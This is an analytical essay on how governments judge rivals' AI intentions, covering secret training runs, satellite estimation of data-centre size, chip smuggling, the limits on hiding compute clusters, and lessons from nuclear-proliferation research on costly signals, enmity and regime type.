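No treaty requires a state or company to tell a foreign government about a training run. In September 2026 OpenAI was planning to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the following month. Outsiders learned from the press that it had dropped the plan. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

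A foreign government that relied on official announcements could not have known that a finished model had failed its tests, but this secrecy was normal. Companies usually keep a model to themselves while they train and test it, because competitors who know what is coming can copy the idea or time their own releases to match. If 99 per cent of developers working for a hostile government would keep a run secret, and 95 per cent of ordinary developers would too, the likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 95, or 1.04. An observer who put the odds that a developer was working for a hostile government at 1 to 10 would raise them only to 1.04 to 10 after learning that it had kept a run secret. These percentages are invented, but the ratio stays close to 1 as long as most ordinary developers are secretive.

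Developers can be equally vague about land. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data* explains that many American zoning codes have no category for data centres, so developers may ask for land zoned as "light industrial". Project Sail, an enormous data centre in Coweta County, Georgia, was first discussed as a rezoning question. Vague land applications of this kind are routine, and they are a poor reason to suspect the owner of anything worse than wanting to avoid attention during planning.

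Commercial secrecy tends to end because a company has to release a model to earn money from it directly. It is normal for a training run to stay secret for three months, but a very capable model that nobody outside the developer had used after two years would be harder to explain. Long delays can still have innocent reasons. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission on China that Mythos was not available to try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do.

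ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how China might handle an equivalent model. The developer might simply release it, or give it to ministries first, then to trusted companies and only later to the public. Or it could keep the model inside laboratories and ministries, so that foreigners heard only rumours. Many American officials would probably find even giving it to ministries first sinister, although Anthropic staged its release in a fairly similar way.

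### Finding a data centre and estimating its size

Buildings are much harder to keep secret than models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation finds data centres and works out what they can do. Its researchers usually start with text, such as a company announcement, a news story or a building permit, and then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse, they look for cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

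The cooling equipment then gives the size:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computers use, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used their model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The towers' water flow, listed in a permit document, converts to almost exactly the same figure. Product specifications suggest the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where the researchers had an independent figure, their estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it.

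Misidentifying equipment can throw off an estimate. Epoch AI's model first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling units outside but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips run hotter.

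Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana draws more power than SpaceX's Colossus 2 (1,037 MW versus 946 MW) but has less computing capacity (the equivalent of 818,000 H100s versus 1.1 million). Knowing which chips the owner bought, and when, therefore helps a good deal in estimating capacity.

Even a close estimate of a data centre's size can leave it unclear who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists Google DeepMind as its user, but marks that identification as "speculative". AI companies rent much of their compute from other firms, and the contracts often do not reveal which building serves which customer. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30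 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or less publicised sites rather than secret ones, and a government with its own satellites could presumably find more of it.

### Power, chips and people

Data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, *How to Catch a GPU* points out that refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines do the same. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Checking electricity records also requires the local utility's help, and a rival government would have to obtain the records by spying.

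An owner could avoid the grid by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with naval reactors might be able to generate that much covertly.

Chips are easier to trace because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

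Smuggled chips are hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, using evidence from exports and from the Chinese market. Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted from export. The paper adjusts this figure for false allegations and assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion comes to light, with 25 per cent as the central guess, which gives about 530,000. For the Chinese market, it multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one sells and gets about 700,000. The agreement between the two results is only mildly reassuring, because both intervals are very wide and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

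In one of the larger cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The known buyers are more ordinary than the secret government project that officials naturally suspect when chips go missing. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and one broker's $120 million order was for a maker of electrical appliances.

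Some buyers barely hid their plans. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of projects, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that local authorities had approved despite American restrictions on the chips. Diversion is therefore good evidence that someone wants to evade export controls, but little evidence of what they want the chips for.

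People reveal things that satellites can't. Job advertisements show what skills a laboratory needs, and a rival can notice when well-known researchers move. Employees also talk. In May 2026, current and former American officials described a secret $9 billion request to buy AI chips for the country's spy agencies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). A company with thousands of engineers will probably not keep its secrets much better. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who drew a similar lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord argued that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

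### What stays out of sight

A rival who knows a data centre's size still cannot see what it computes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute by adding up demand, but has to guess the amount for a category that includes state surveillance, industrial systems and military-related uses. Its author is less confident in this figure, 45,000 H100-equivalents, than in any other, and notes that military use "leaves essentially no public trace".

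Algorithmic advances are even harder to detect. A few researchers can develop a better training method on existing machines and describe it in a short document. Outsiders find out when somebody publishes, leaks or steals it, or when a new model performs better than its compute would suggest.

A model's owner might use it only in-house for months to write code, look for security flaws or speed up research, while the public product stays the same. Rivals can test the public product, but they have to guess how far ahead the private model is.

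### How large a secret cluster could be

Estimates of how large a data centre an owner could hide start with the smallest one that satellites can reliably detect. *How to Catch a GPU* puts that limit at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, if the owner doesn't try to conceal the site. The figure is based largely on one open study, by Joshua Clymer, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

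The explanation is again cooling. A centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. If nearly every such centre has them, a tower is about 33 times as likely on one of these centres as on another small commercial building (a likelihood ratio of 33). Towers are about equally likely on hostile data centres and other data centres, so they provide almost no evidence of hostility. Smaller clusters can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or an office block.

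The last column of the table gives the time each cluster would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large plant | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

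At present, a cluster small enough to escape satellite detection without disguise would need most of a year or longer for a run of this size. That is fairly reassuring for observers, but it may not last. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a year, 1,000 chips will be able to do in 9.5 months what takes 10,000 chips that long today, and observers won't be able to identify a cluster that small by its chillers.

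Deliberate concealment raises the limit on how large a cluster can go undetected. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. It also sets a rough upper bound of a million chips, the number that would probably remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of sales records. A hidden cluster could be that large only if one owner had collected nearly every missing chip in the world.

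Exotic locations offer limited help in hiding a training run. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a training cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large clusters need constant repairs by hand. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours. An underwater cluster would need a huge amount of spare equipment, and the ships that laid its cables would attract attention. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as some other industry.

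The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before a future agreement with the United States to slow AI development. A reader quotes this range in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China begins a year before the deal, that both countries act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group's median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents the same estimate in terms of the chips that could be found, saying that the two governments could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

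The median of 1.5 million assumes a future world with many more chips. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a global stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the same percentages of that stock would be 22,000 to 310,000. This overlaps with the range in *How to Catch a GPU*, but the AI Futures Project's researchers disagreed about the modelling and call their uncertainty substantial. The estimate also depends on a deal that opens sales records to both sides. Without one, a rival would have less information, but the side hiding chips would also have less reason to pay for elaborate concealment.

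### Concealment that would still be informative

No rule requires anyone to declare a data centre, so an owner who spends heavily to hide one is doing something unusual. A company may keep its name off a zoning request, but it rarely buries its cooling plant, generates its own power in secret and does without outside customers, because its investors would object. A large site with all three of these features would be much better evidence of a state project than an undisclosed training run is.

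But a state might hide a site because it fears attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, recommends that the United States consider hiding and dispersing parts of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not destroy it. If the United States did so, China would have to judge whether the concealed data centres were hidden for protection or for a more threatening purpose. Iran said it had hidden Fordow for protection, and its breach of a duty to declare the site helped other governments reject that explanation.

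Military custody is evidence of how AI is being used, but it is common. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in China's data-centre buildout (about one in ten) had ties to the army, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. That category is broad enough to include organisations with no role in the army's own AI work. American spy agencies are also buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. A rival would learn more if an army took over a company's best model and largest cluster, because the company would be giving up its main source of income.

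In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Fission was then an academic subject, so the physicists had no commercial reason to all stop publishing at once. AI companies, however, have been publishing less for years because their methods have become valuable. Silence would be stronger evidence of a secret project if it came from a group that had always published, or if researchers from competing companies dropped out of public view in the same month.

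Missing compute is harder to interpret than missing nuclear material because records of chips are poor. If a country had declared all its chips and inspectors could not find 50,000 of them, they would have a discrepancy to investigate. At present, an analyst who finds a gap has usually compared two figures that were not intended to match.

### Worst-case guesses

In April 2026, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reported such a gap. The Chinese industry ministry's figure for the country's AI computing power, 1,882 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), was more than 6,000 times China's total in the Top500 list of supercomputers, and some experts spoke of a possible "dark pool". But Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, and it tests them on high-precision arithmetic that AI seldom uses. At 10^15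 operations per second for each H100, the ministry's figure is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, while Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a Chinese total of about two million. If the ministry counts in the lower-precision arithmetic usual for AI, existing estimates already included nearly all of the dark pool.

Governments can make the same mistake with more serious consequences, and this is the main reason not to dismiss secrecy as a cause of alarm. If a developer says nothing, a suspicious government stays as suspicious as before, whereas disclosure could have reassured it somewhat. In the invented example above, only 1 per cent of hostile developers disclose their runs, against 5 per cent of ordinary ones, so disclosure would cut the odds of hostility to a fifth. The effect would be smaller if a hostile developer could disclose one run and hide another, but an ordinary company that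 says nothing still misses some chance to reassure.

Secrecy can also provoke the behaviour each side fears. Lohn argues that China has more reason to steal when it cannot test a model, and an American company that discovers the theft will take it as proof of hostile intent. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that if rivals threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Mazarr does not think either government has reached that point. He reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which wide adoption matters as much as having the best model.

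## Leaders' statements about bombs and about AI supremacy

Governments that keep their laboratories closed still talk about them in public. A leader who announces that the country will build a bomb gives rivals direct evidence of an intention they would otherwise have to infer from satellite images and smuggled parts. Leaders talk about winning at AI far more often than about building bombs, but it is much harder to know what rivals should conclude from those statements.

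### Why a bomb pledge is believable

Nearly every government with an enrichment plant says that the plant is peaceful, whether it wants electricity or a bomb. The claim is easy to make, and a government that wants a bomb makes it to avoid trouble. The claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning that it provides almost no evidence of what the government intends.

A promise to build a bomb is different because other governments may respond by imposing sanctions, ending sales of nuclear equipment or attacking the plants. A leader with no interest in weapons would gain very little by running those risks. Political scientists call such a promise a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that others believe because a state with different intentions would find it too risky. Even a leader who does want the bomb has good reason to keep quiet, so pledges are rare and silence is only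 weak evidence that a state isn't seeking weapons.

In 1974 the Shah of Iran said that Iran would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think", which worried governments abroad. But some leaders also have audiences who like such statements. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, thinks that Nasser was probably sincere when he promised in 1961 to match an Israeli bomb, but may also have been trying to appeal to the Egyptian public and other Arab leaders.

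### Did rivals react to the pledges?

Fuhrmann wrote that paper for a political science conference to test whether costly signals changed how other states behaved. He took every country that had an enrichment or reprocessing plant but had not openly tested a bomb, and paired it with its neighbours and the major powers for each year from 1945 to 2000. He counted how often the neighbour or major power started a militarized dispute with that country. If rivals believe costly signals, they should start more disputes with countries that promise to build a bomb and fewer with countries that send reassuring signals.

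A country counted as having made a pledge if a leader or cabinet-level official had said unambiguously in the previous five years that it would get nuclear weapons. Remarks about every nation's right to defend itself did not qualify. Thirteen countries made such a pledge while their nuclear status was still unclear, and some, including Iraq, Pakistan and South Korea, did so more than once. All three ran weapons programmes at some point, but only Pakistan built a bomb.

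Fuhrmann also examined two reassuring signals. One is joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a member risks its reputation if inspectors catch it cheating. The other is generating a lot of nuclear electricity, because an enrichment plant makes economic sense only for a country with many reactors to supply. He also looked at whether a country's leader had once taken part in a rebellion, since other governments might expect a former rebel to take risks and break rules. The CIA, for example, wrote in 1961 that Fidel Castro had "a constant need to rebel".

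| Feature of the latent state | Disputes against it, simple comparison | With other factors controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb pledge in the last five years | About twice as common | No significant effect |
| Membership of the treaty | About 40 per cent rarer | No significant effect |
| Large nuclear power programme | Nearly 30 per cent rarer | No significant effect |
| Leader is a former rebel | Three times as common | 67 per cent more likely |

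The simple comparisons all fit the theory, but countries that promise a bomb probably already have more dangerous neighbours, who might have threatened them anyway. Once Fuhrmann controlled for past disputes, distance, trade, military strength, alliances and democracy, none of the three costly signals had a statistically significant effect. He got the same result for all three when he looked only at rivals, who should care most. Pledges and treaty membership also had no significant effect when he looked only at democracies, whose promises should be more credible. He concludes that costly signals may be less effective than many scholars assume.

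The evidence against pledges is weaker than it sounds. Fuhrmann's main estimate is that a pledge raises the odds of a dispute by about a third, with a 95 per cent interval running from a fall of a fifth to more than a doubling. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with the doubling in the simple comparison. The estimates for pledges and for former rebels are also too close, given their margins of error, for the study to establish that having been a rebel matters more than making a pledge.

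Controlling for past disputes may also hide part of a pledge's effect. Pledges and earlier disputes between the two countries both stay in the data for five years. If a pledge provoked a confrontation in its first year, the analysis would control for that confrontation as a past dispute by the third year and attribute less of any later trouble to the pledge.

The finding about former rebels disappeared when Fuhrmann restricted the sample to rivals. When he looked only at attacks or serious plans to attack nuclear sites, he had 40 cases, and his main rules excluded 21 of them. The rebel effect became significant only after he widened the sample to include Israel's plans to bomb Pakistan's plants. The 2023 study of hawks and doves also found no detectable link between a leader's type and being attacked. China and the United States are already rivals, so the biographies of their leaders are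 probably a poor guide to how alarmed each will be.

### What leaders have said about AI

American politicians have talked about AI as a race for years. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. No president had to follow this advice, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite it as part of their evidence that many Americans believe a race is under way.

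The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 was official policy, and its opening line described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan sought dominance mainly by getting other countries to adopt American technology, though a foreign reader could easily take the word to mean power over other countries. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is an aggressive commercial aim, similar to one that a company selling word processors could have.

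President Trump put it more bluntly in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins".

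Trump repeated the line in capitals on Truth Social, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), in the same post he attacked Amodei by name and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown. He was therefore using China in an argument with Americans about regulation and data centres. The slogan is also vague about what the winner wins, and he did not threaten the loser.

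Chinese President Xi Jinping used much milder words that month, when he visited the White House on 24 September. In his speech at the welcome ceremony, published in full in Chinese as *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), he called both countries AI powers with a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Speaking of competition in general, he said it should be a race in which each country tries to catch up with the other, not a fight that one side must lose. On AI in particular, he told Trump that the two sides should use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

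The costly-signal argument applies to these statements too. The Chinese government would have good reason to speak of cooperation while its president was a guest in Washington, whether or not it hoped to dominate others with AI. Xi's words may be sincere, but a rival cannot tell from the words alone, so they deserve about as much weight as an assurance that an enrichment plant is peaceful.

Planning documents are somewhat better evidence because officials use them to decide where money goes. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer reports that the more recent AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A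 secret programme would not appear in these documents, but a large public effort would need provincial governments and state companies to know about it.

### How each side reports the other

Governments learn much of what a rival says through translations, headlines and the rival's critics. As Transformer points out, the Chinese term usually translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An American analyst who reads "AGI" in a translated Chinese document may think it means a system that gives its owner a decisive advantage, even if the official who wrote it meant factory software.

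American companies and officials also treated China's published goals as evidence of a race. Soon after the 2017 plan came out, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The 2026 US intelligence assessment still stressed China's aim of becoming the most influential AI power by 2030. China does have that aim, but a government could pursue it to gain markets and prestige or to coerce its neighbours.

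Chinese state media often treat American talk about AI as salesmanship. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) called the intelligence assessment "hysterical" and accused the United States of "threat inflation" that serves American industry. It emphasized a *Wired* report that Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund backed by technology investors, had paid influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to promote its message. The article is propaganda, and it treats American statements about China more harshly than it would treat Chinese ones. Still, its explanation is less alarming than it might have been, because readers who accept it will think that American companies want contracts and light regulation, not that Washington is preparing an attack.

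Chinese officials were more restrained. After reports that the American side had accused Chinese companies of copying American AI, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for an end to false accusations and said the two AI powers should cooperate (Wan and Feng, *外交部：中美都是人工智能大国 应加强合作*, 2026). When a questioner noted after Xi's visit that American officials had written "superintelligence" instead of "AI" in their account of the results, the ministry replied mildly that China respected the American wording (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announcing the same results, used "artificial intelligence".

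Headlines can change the emphasis of a leader's statement without misquoting it. Xinhua's headline about Xi's talks put cooperation first, while the American outlet Semafor led with competition in *Xi calls for 'healthy' competition between China and US* (Ruberry, 2026). Both fit what Xi said. On 23 September a Nigerian newspaper ran *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) and attributed that headline to Trump, although the article's summary mentioned only a "decisive global advantage" for the winner. Readers who saw only the headline would have seen a more threatening statement.

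### A pledge and a boast in numbers

Suppose an observer puts the odds at 1 to 10 that a country with a new enrichment plant wants a bomb, and gives the same odds that a country with a large AI buildout means to use AI to attack, coerce or lastingly dominate others. The percentages below are invented to show how much a public statement should change those odds.

| | Promise to build a bomb | Boast about winning at AI |
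|---|---|---|
| Leaders with hostile aims who say it | 20% | 88% |
| Other leaders who say it | 2% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.1 |
| Odds after hearing it | 10 to 10 | 1.1 to 10 |
| Probability of hostile aims | From 9% to 50% | From 9% to 10% |

The pledge matters because few leaders without a bomb programme would make it, although most leaders who want a bomb also stay quiet. Nearly every leader boasts about AI supremacy, so a boast hardly matters. About 25 boasts would change the odds as much as one pledge, but only if each boast were independent of the others. Trump's remarks in September were far from independent because they repeated one slogan in one domestic argument, so an observer should count them roughly once.

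The boast has a low ratio in this example because I've assumed that leaders get something for making it. -

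## Enmity, regime type and who is alarmed by whom

The same boast, or the same building, can frighten one government and leave another fairly calm. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 but never attacked Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb too and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. Who owned the plants explains much of the difference. Ownership matters at least as much in AI, because observers can tell so little about a data centre's purpose from the building that they rely on what they already think of the country that built it.

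### Iraq and Algeria

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* attributes Israel's restraint towards Algeria partly to the two countries' limited history of conflict. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Algeria had given the Arab side some support in 1967 and 1973 but had never fought a major war against Israel. Israeli leaders could therefore suspect Algeria of wanting a bomb and still find it less worrying than Iraq.

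Two judgements go into that kind of worry:

danger to the observer = chance that the owner builds a weapon × chance that the owner uses it against the observer

Suppose Iraq and Algeria each had a 50 per cent chance of building a bomb, and that, once armed, Iraq had a 20 per cent chance of using it against Israel and Algeria a 2 per cent chance. The chance of a nuclear attack on Israel would then be 10 per cent from Iraq and 1 per cent from Algeria. These numbers are invented, but they show how Israel could reasonably treat the two countries differently without knowing anything more about Iraq's plans.

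Enmity also affects the first judgement. France had supplied Iraq's reactor for peaceful use only, and the IAEA had it under safeguards, but Israel still believed that Saddam Hussein meant to make plutonium with it. Fuhrmann argues that a history of conflict erodes trust until officials assume the worst about almost anything a rival does, as Americans did with Soviet policies at the height of the Cold War. He adds that Iraq made matters worse with hostile statements about Israel.

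A country with violent enemies has more reason to want a bomb, so an observer should start with higher odds that it is seeking one. It is a mistake to count the enmity again with each new piece of evidence. In the invented example below, a country with a bomb programme is twice as likely as other countries to build a certain reactor, and half as likely to let inspectors in.

| | Friendly owner | Hostile owner | Hostile owner, worst-case reading |
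|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of a bomb programme | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| After the reactor appears | 2 to 10 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| After the owner admits inspectors | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Probability of a bomb programme | 9% | 50% | 80% |

The analyst in the last column assumes that an enemy would build a reactor for only one reason and that the inspections are a trick. Neither assumption is based on evidence about the reactor, but together they raise the probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

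Data centres make this mistake easier to make. A state with hostile intent is about as likely to build a large data centre as one without it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so satellite images of one should barely change a careful observer's estimate of that intent. An American official who says that China's new data centres prove hostile intent is mostly repeating an earlier opinion of China.

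### Which programmes provoked plans for an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested what leads governments to attack nuclear facilities. They compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, such facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They counted a country as having seriously considered a strike if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never happened, asked another country for help with one, or argued for one in private. Including these cases brings the data closer to what governments believed, since a government that called off a raid at the last minute was presumably alarmed.

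A country was more likely to attack, or plan to attack, if it had fought the builder before, if the builder was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and concern about international condemnation did not seem to either.

Fuhrmann's chapter complicates the finding about condemnation. India dropped its plans to bomb Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant partly because officials feared condemnation from other countries. If the data count a cancelled plan as a case, a fear that stops governments only at the last step will not reduce the number of cases. The study is therefore probably better evidence about who alarms whom than about what stops an alarmed government from attacking.

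The evidence on autocracy looks very strong at first. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India considered building a bomb or built one. He suggests that legislatures and courts make democratic leaders less likely to act on a whim. Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser during the 1991 Gulf War, thought that Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more threatening.

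But a country's being a democracy did little to reassure states that had already fought a war with it. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian sites in 1984. Other democracies had powerful allies. The United States would not have bombed British plants in the early 1950s regardless of whether Britain was a democracy, so some of the protection that seems to come from democracy may come from alliances. Divergent interests can also matter without a past war. In the 1970s the Soviet Union, which had never gone to war with South Africa, asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant.

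A government can be right about who its enemies are and still overestimate what a new weapon will do for them. Fuhrmann cites his research with Todd Sechser on more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to demand changes from other states. States with nuclear weapons were no more likely to get what they demanded than states without them. He concludes that fear of blackmail does not justify a preventive strike. Governments that fear domination by a rival's AI have no comparable record to check that fear against.

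### The same bomb under a different government

History offers no case of the same nuclear programme under two kinds of government, so Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support a military strike on it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The experiment also varied whether it was a military ally and how much it traded with the respondent's country, so that people would not take "democracy" as a hint that the country was a friend.

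Respondents were randomly assigned a version to read, so any systematic difference in their answers must have come from the description. Describing the country as a democracy reduced support for a strike by 11.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 5.9 to 17.0). Respondents saw democracies as less threatening and thought attacking them was less moral. Their expectations about an attack's cost or chance of failure explained little of the effect.

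The result covers only part of what an observer of AI has to judge. Later versions of the scenario, which kept its main features, told respondents that the country would have its first bomb within six months, so they had to judge how dangerous the country would be but not what an ambiguous plant was for. The respondents were also members of the public. Intelligence analysts may rely less on a country's form of government, or they may still rely on it but have more elaborate reasons for doing so.

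*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* found in a large survey experiment that the Chinese public, like people in democracies, was more reluctant to use force against democracies than against other states. Other evidence from China is less clear, because Chinese respondents who also learned whether the United Nations had approved the use of force did not seem to distinguish between the two. American democracy might therefore reassure some Chinese citizens, but there is little sign that it reassures their government.

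### The dispute about race

Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), in *Separate but Unequal*, suspected that the word "democracy" made Americans picture a mainly white country, which made them reluctant to attack it. They repeated the experiment with 1,626 American adults in April 2022. A third of them learned only whether the country was a democracy. The rest also read that its population was predominantly white or non-white. If they were right, democracy would reduce support for an attack less when the survey described the country as non-white than when it did not mention race.

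A second survey of 2,659 people that autumn left out the white version. The table shows how much democracy reduced support for a strike, measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What respondents read about race | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Predominantly white | 0.31 | Not included |
| Predominantly non-white | 0.19 | About 0.31 |

The drop in the first survey could easily be chance. Rathbun and colleagues found a clearer pattern among people who scored above the median on ethnocentrism, the belief that their own culture is superior. Democracy mattered a lot to these respondents when the survey did not mention race, but made no difference when the country was non-white. In the second survey, the benefit of being a democracy was about 45 per cent smaller for non-white countries across the whole sample.

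Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and rejected the theory. When the first survey stated the country's race, democracy still reduced support for a strike by a statistically significant 0.25 points. Respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a non-white country than a white one. Tomz and Weeks also checked an earlier survey in which people described the imaginary country in their own words, and nobody had mentioned skin colour. When asked directly in that survey, only 16 per cent of respondents thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, against 6 per cent for a non-democracy.

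This is convincing evidence that race does not erase the effect of democracy, but it leaves open how much race matters. The 45 per cent loss in the second survey narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The margin of error runs from roughly zero to about 90 per cent, and the survey would have needed about 5,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a 50 per cent loss. Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, criticises how Rathbun and colleagues measured associations between words in English texts, but still finds racial associations with an improved method. Patterns in text are only indirect evidence of what makes people support a war.

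The dispute matters for AI because Americans see China as an autocracy, a rival and a mostly non-white country, so a survey that mentions only China cannot separate the effects of the three. Race may also affect estimates of what a country can do. *More Equal the Others* used AI-generated images to vary the race of an imaginary invaded country, and found that race biased American respondents' judgements of its material capabilities. An analyst with a similar bias could misjudge how advanced a rival's AI is and what the rival wants it for.

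### How Washington and Beijing read each other

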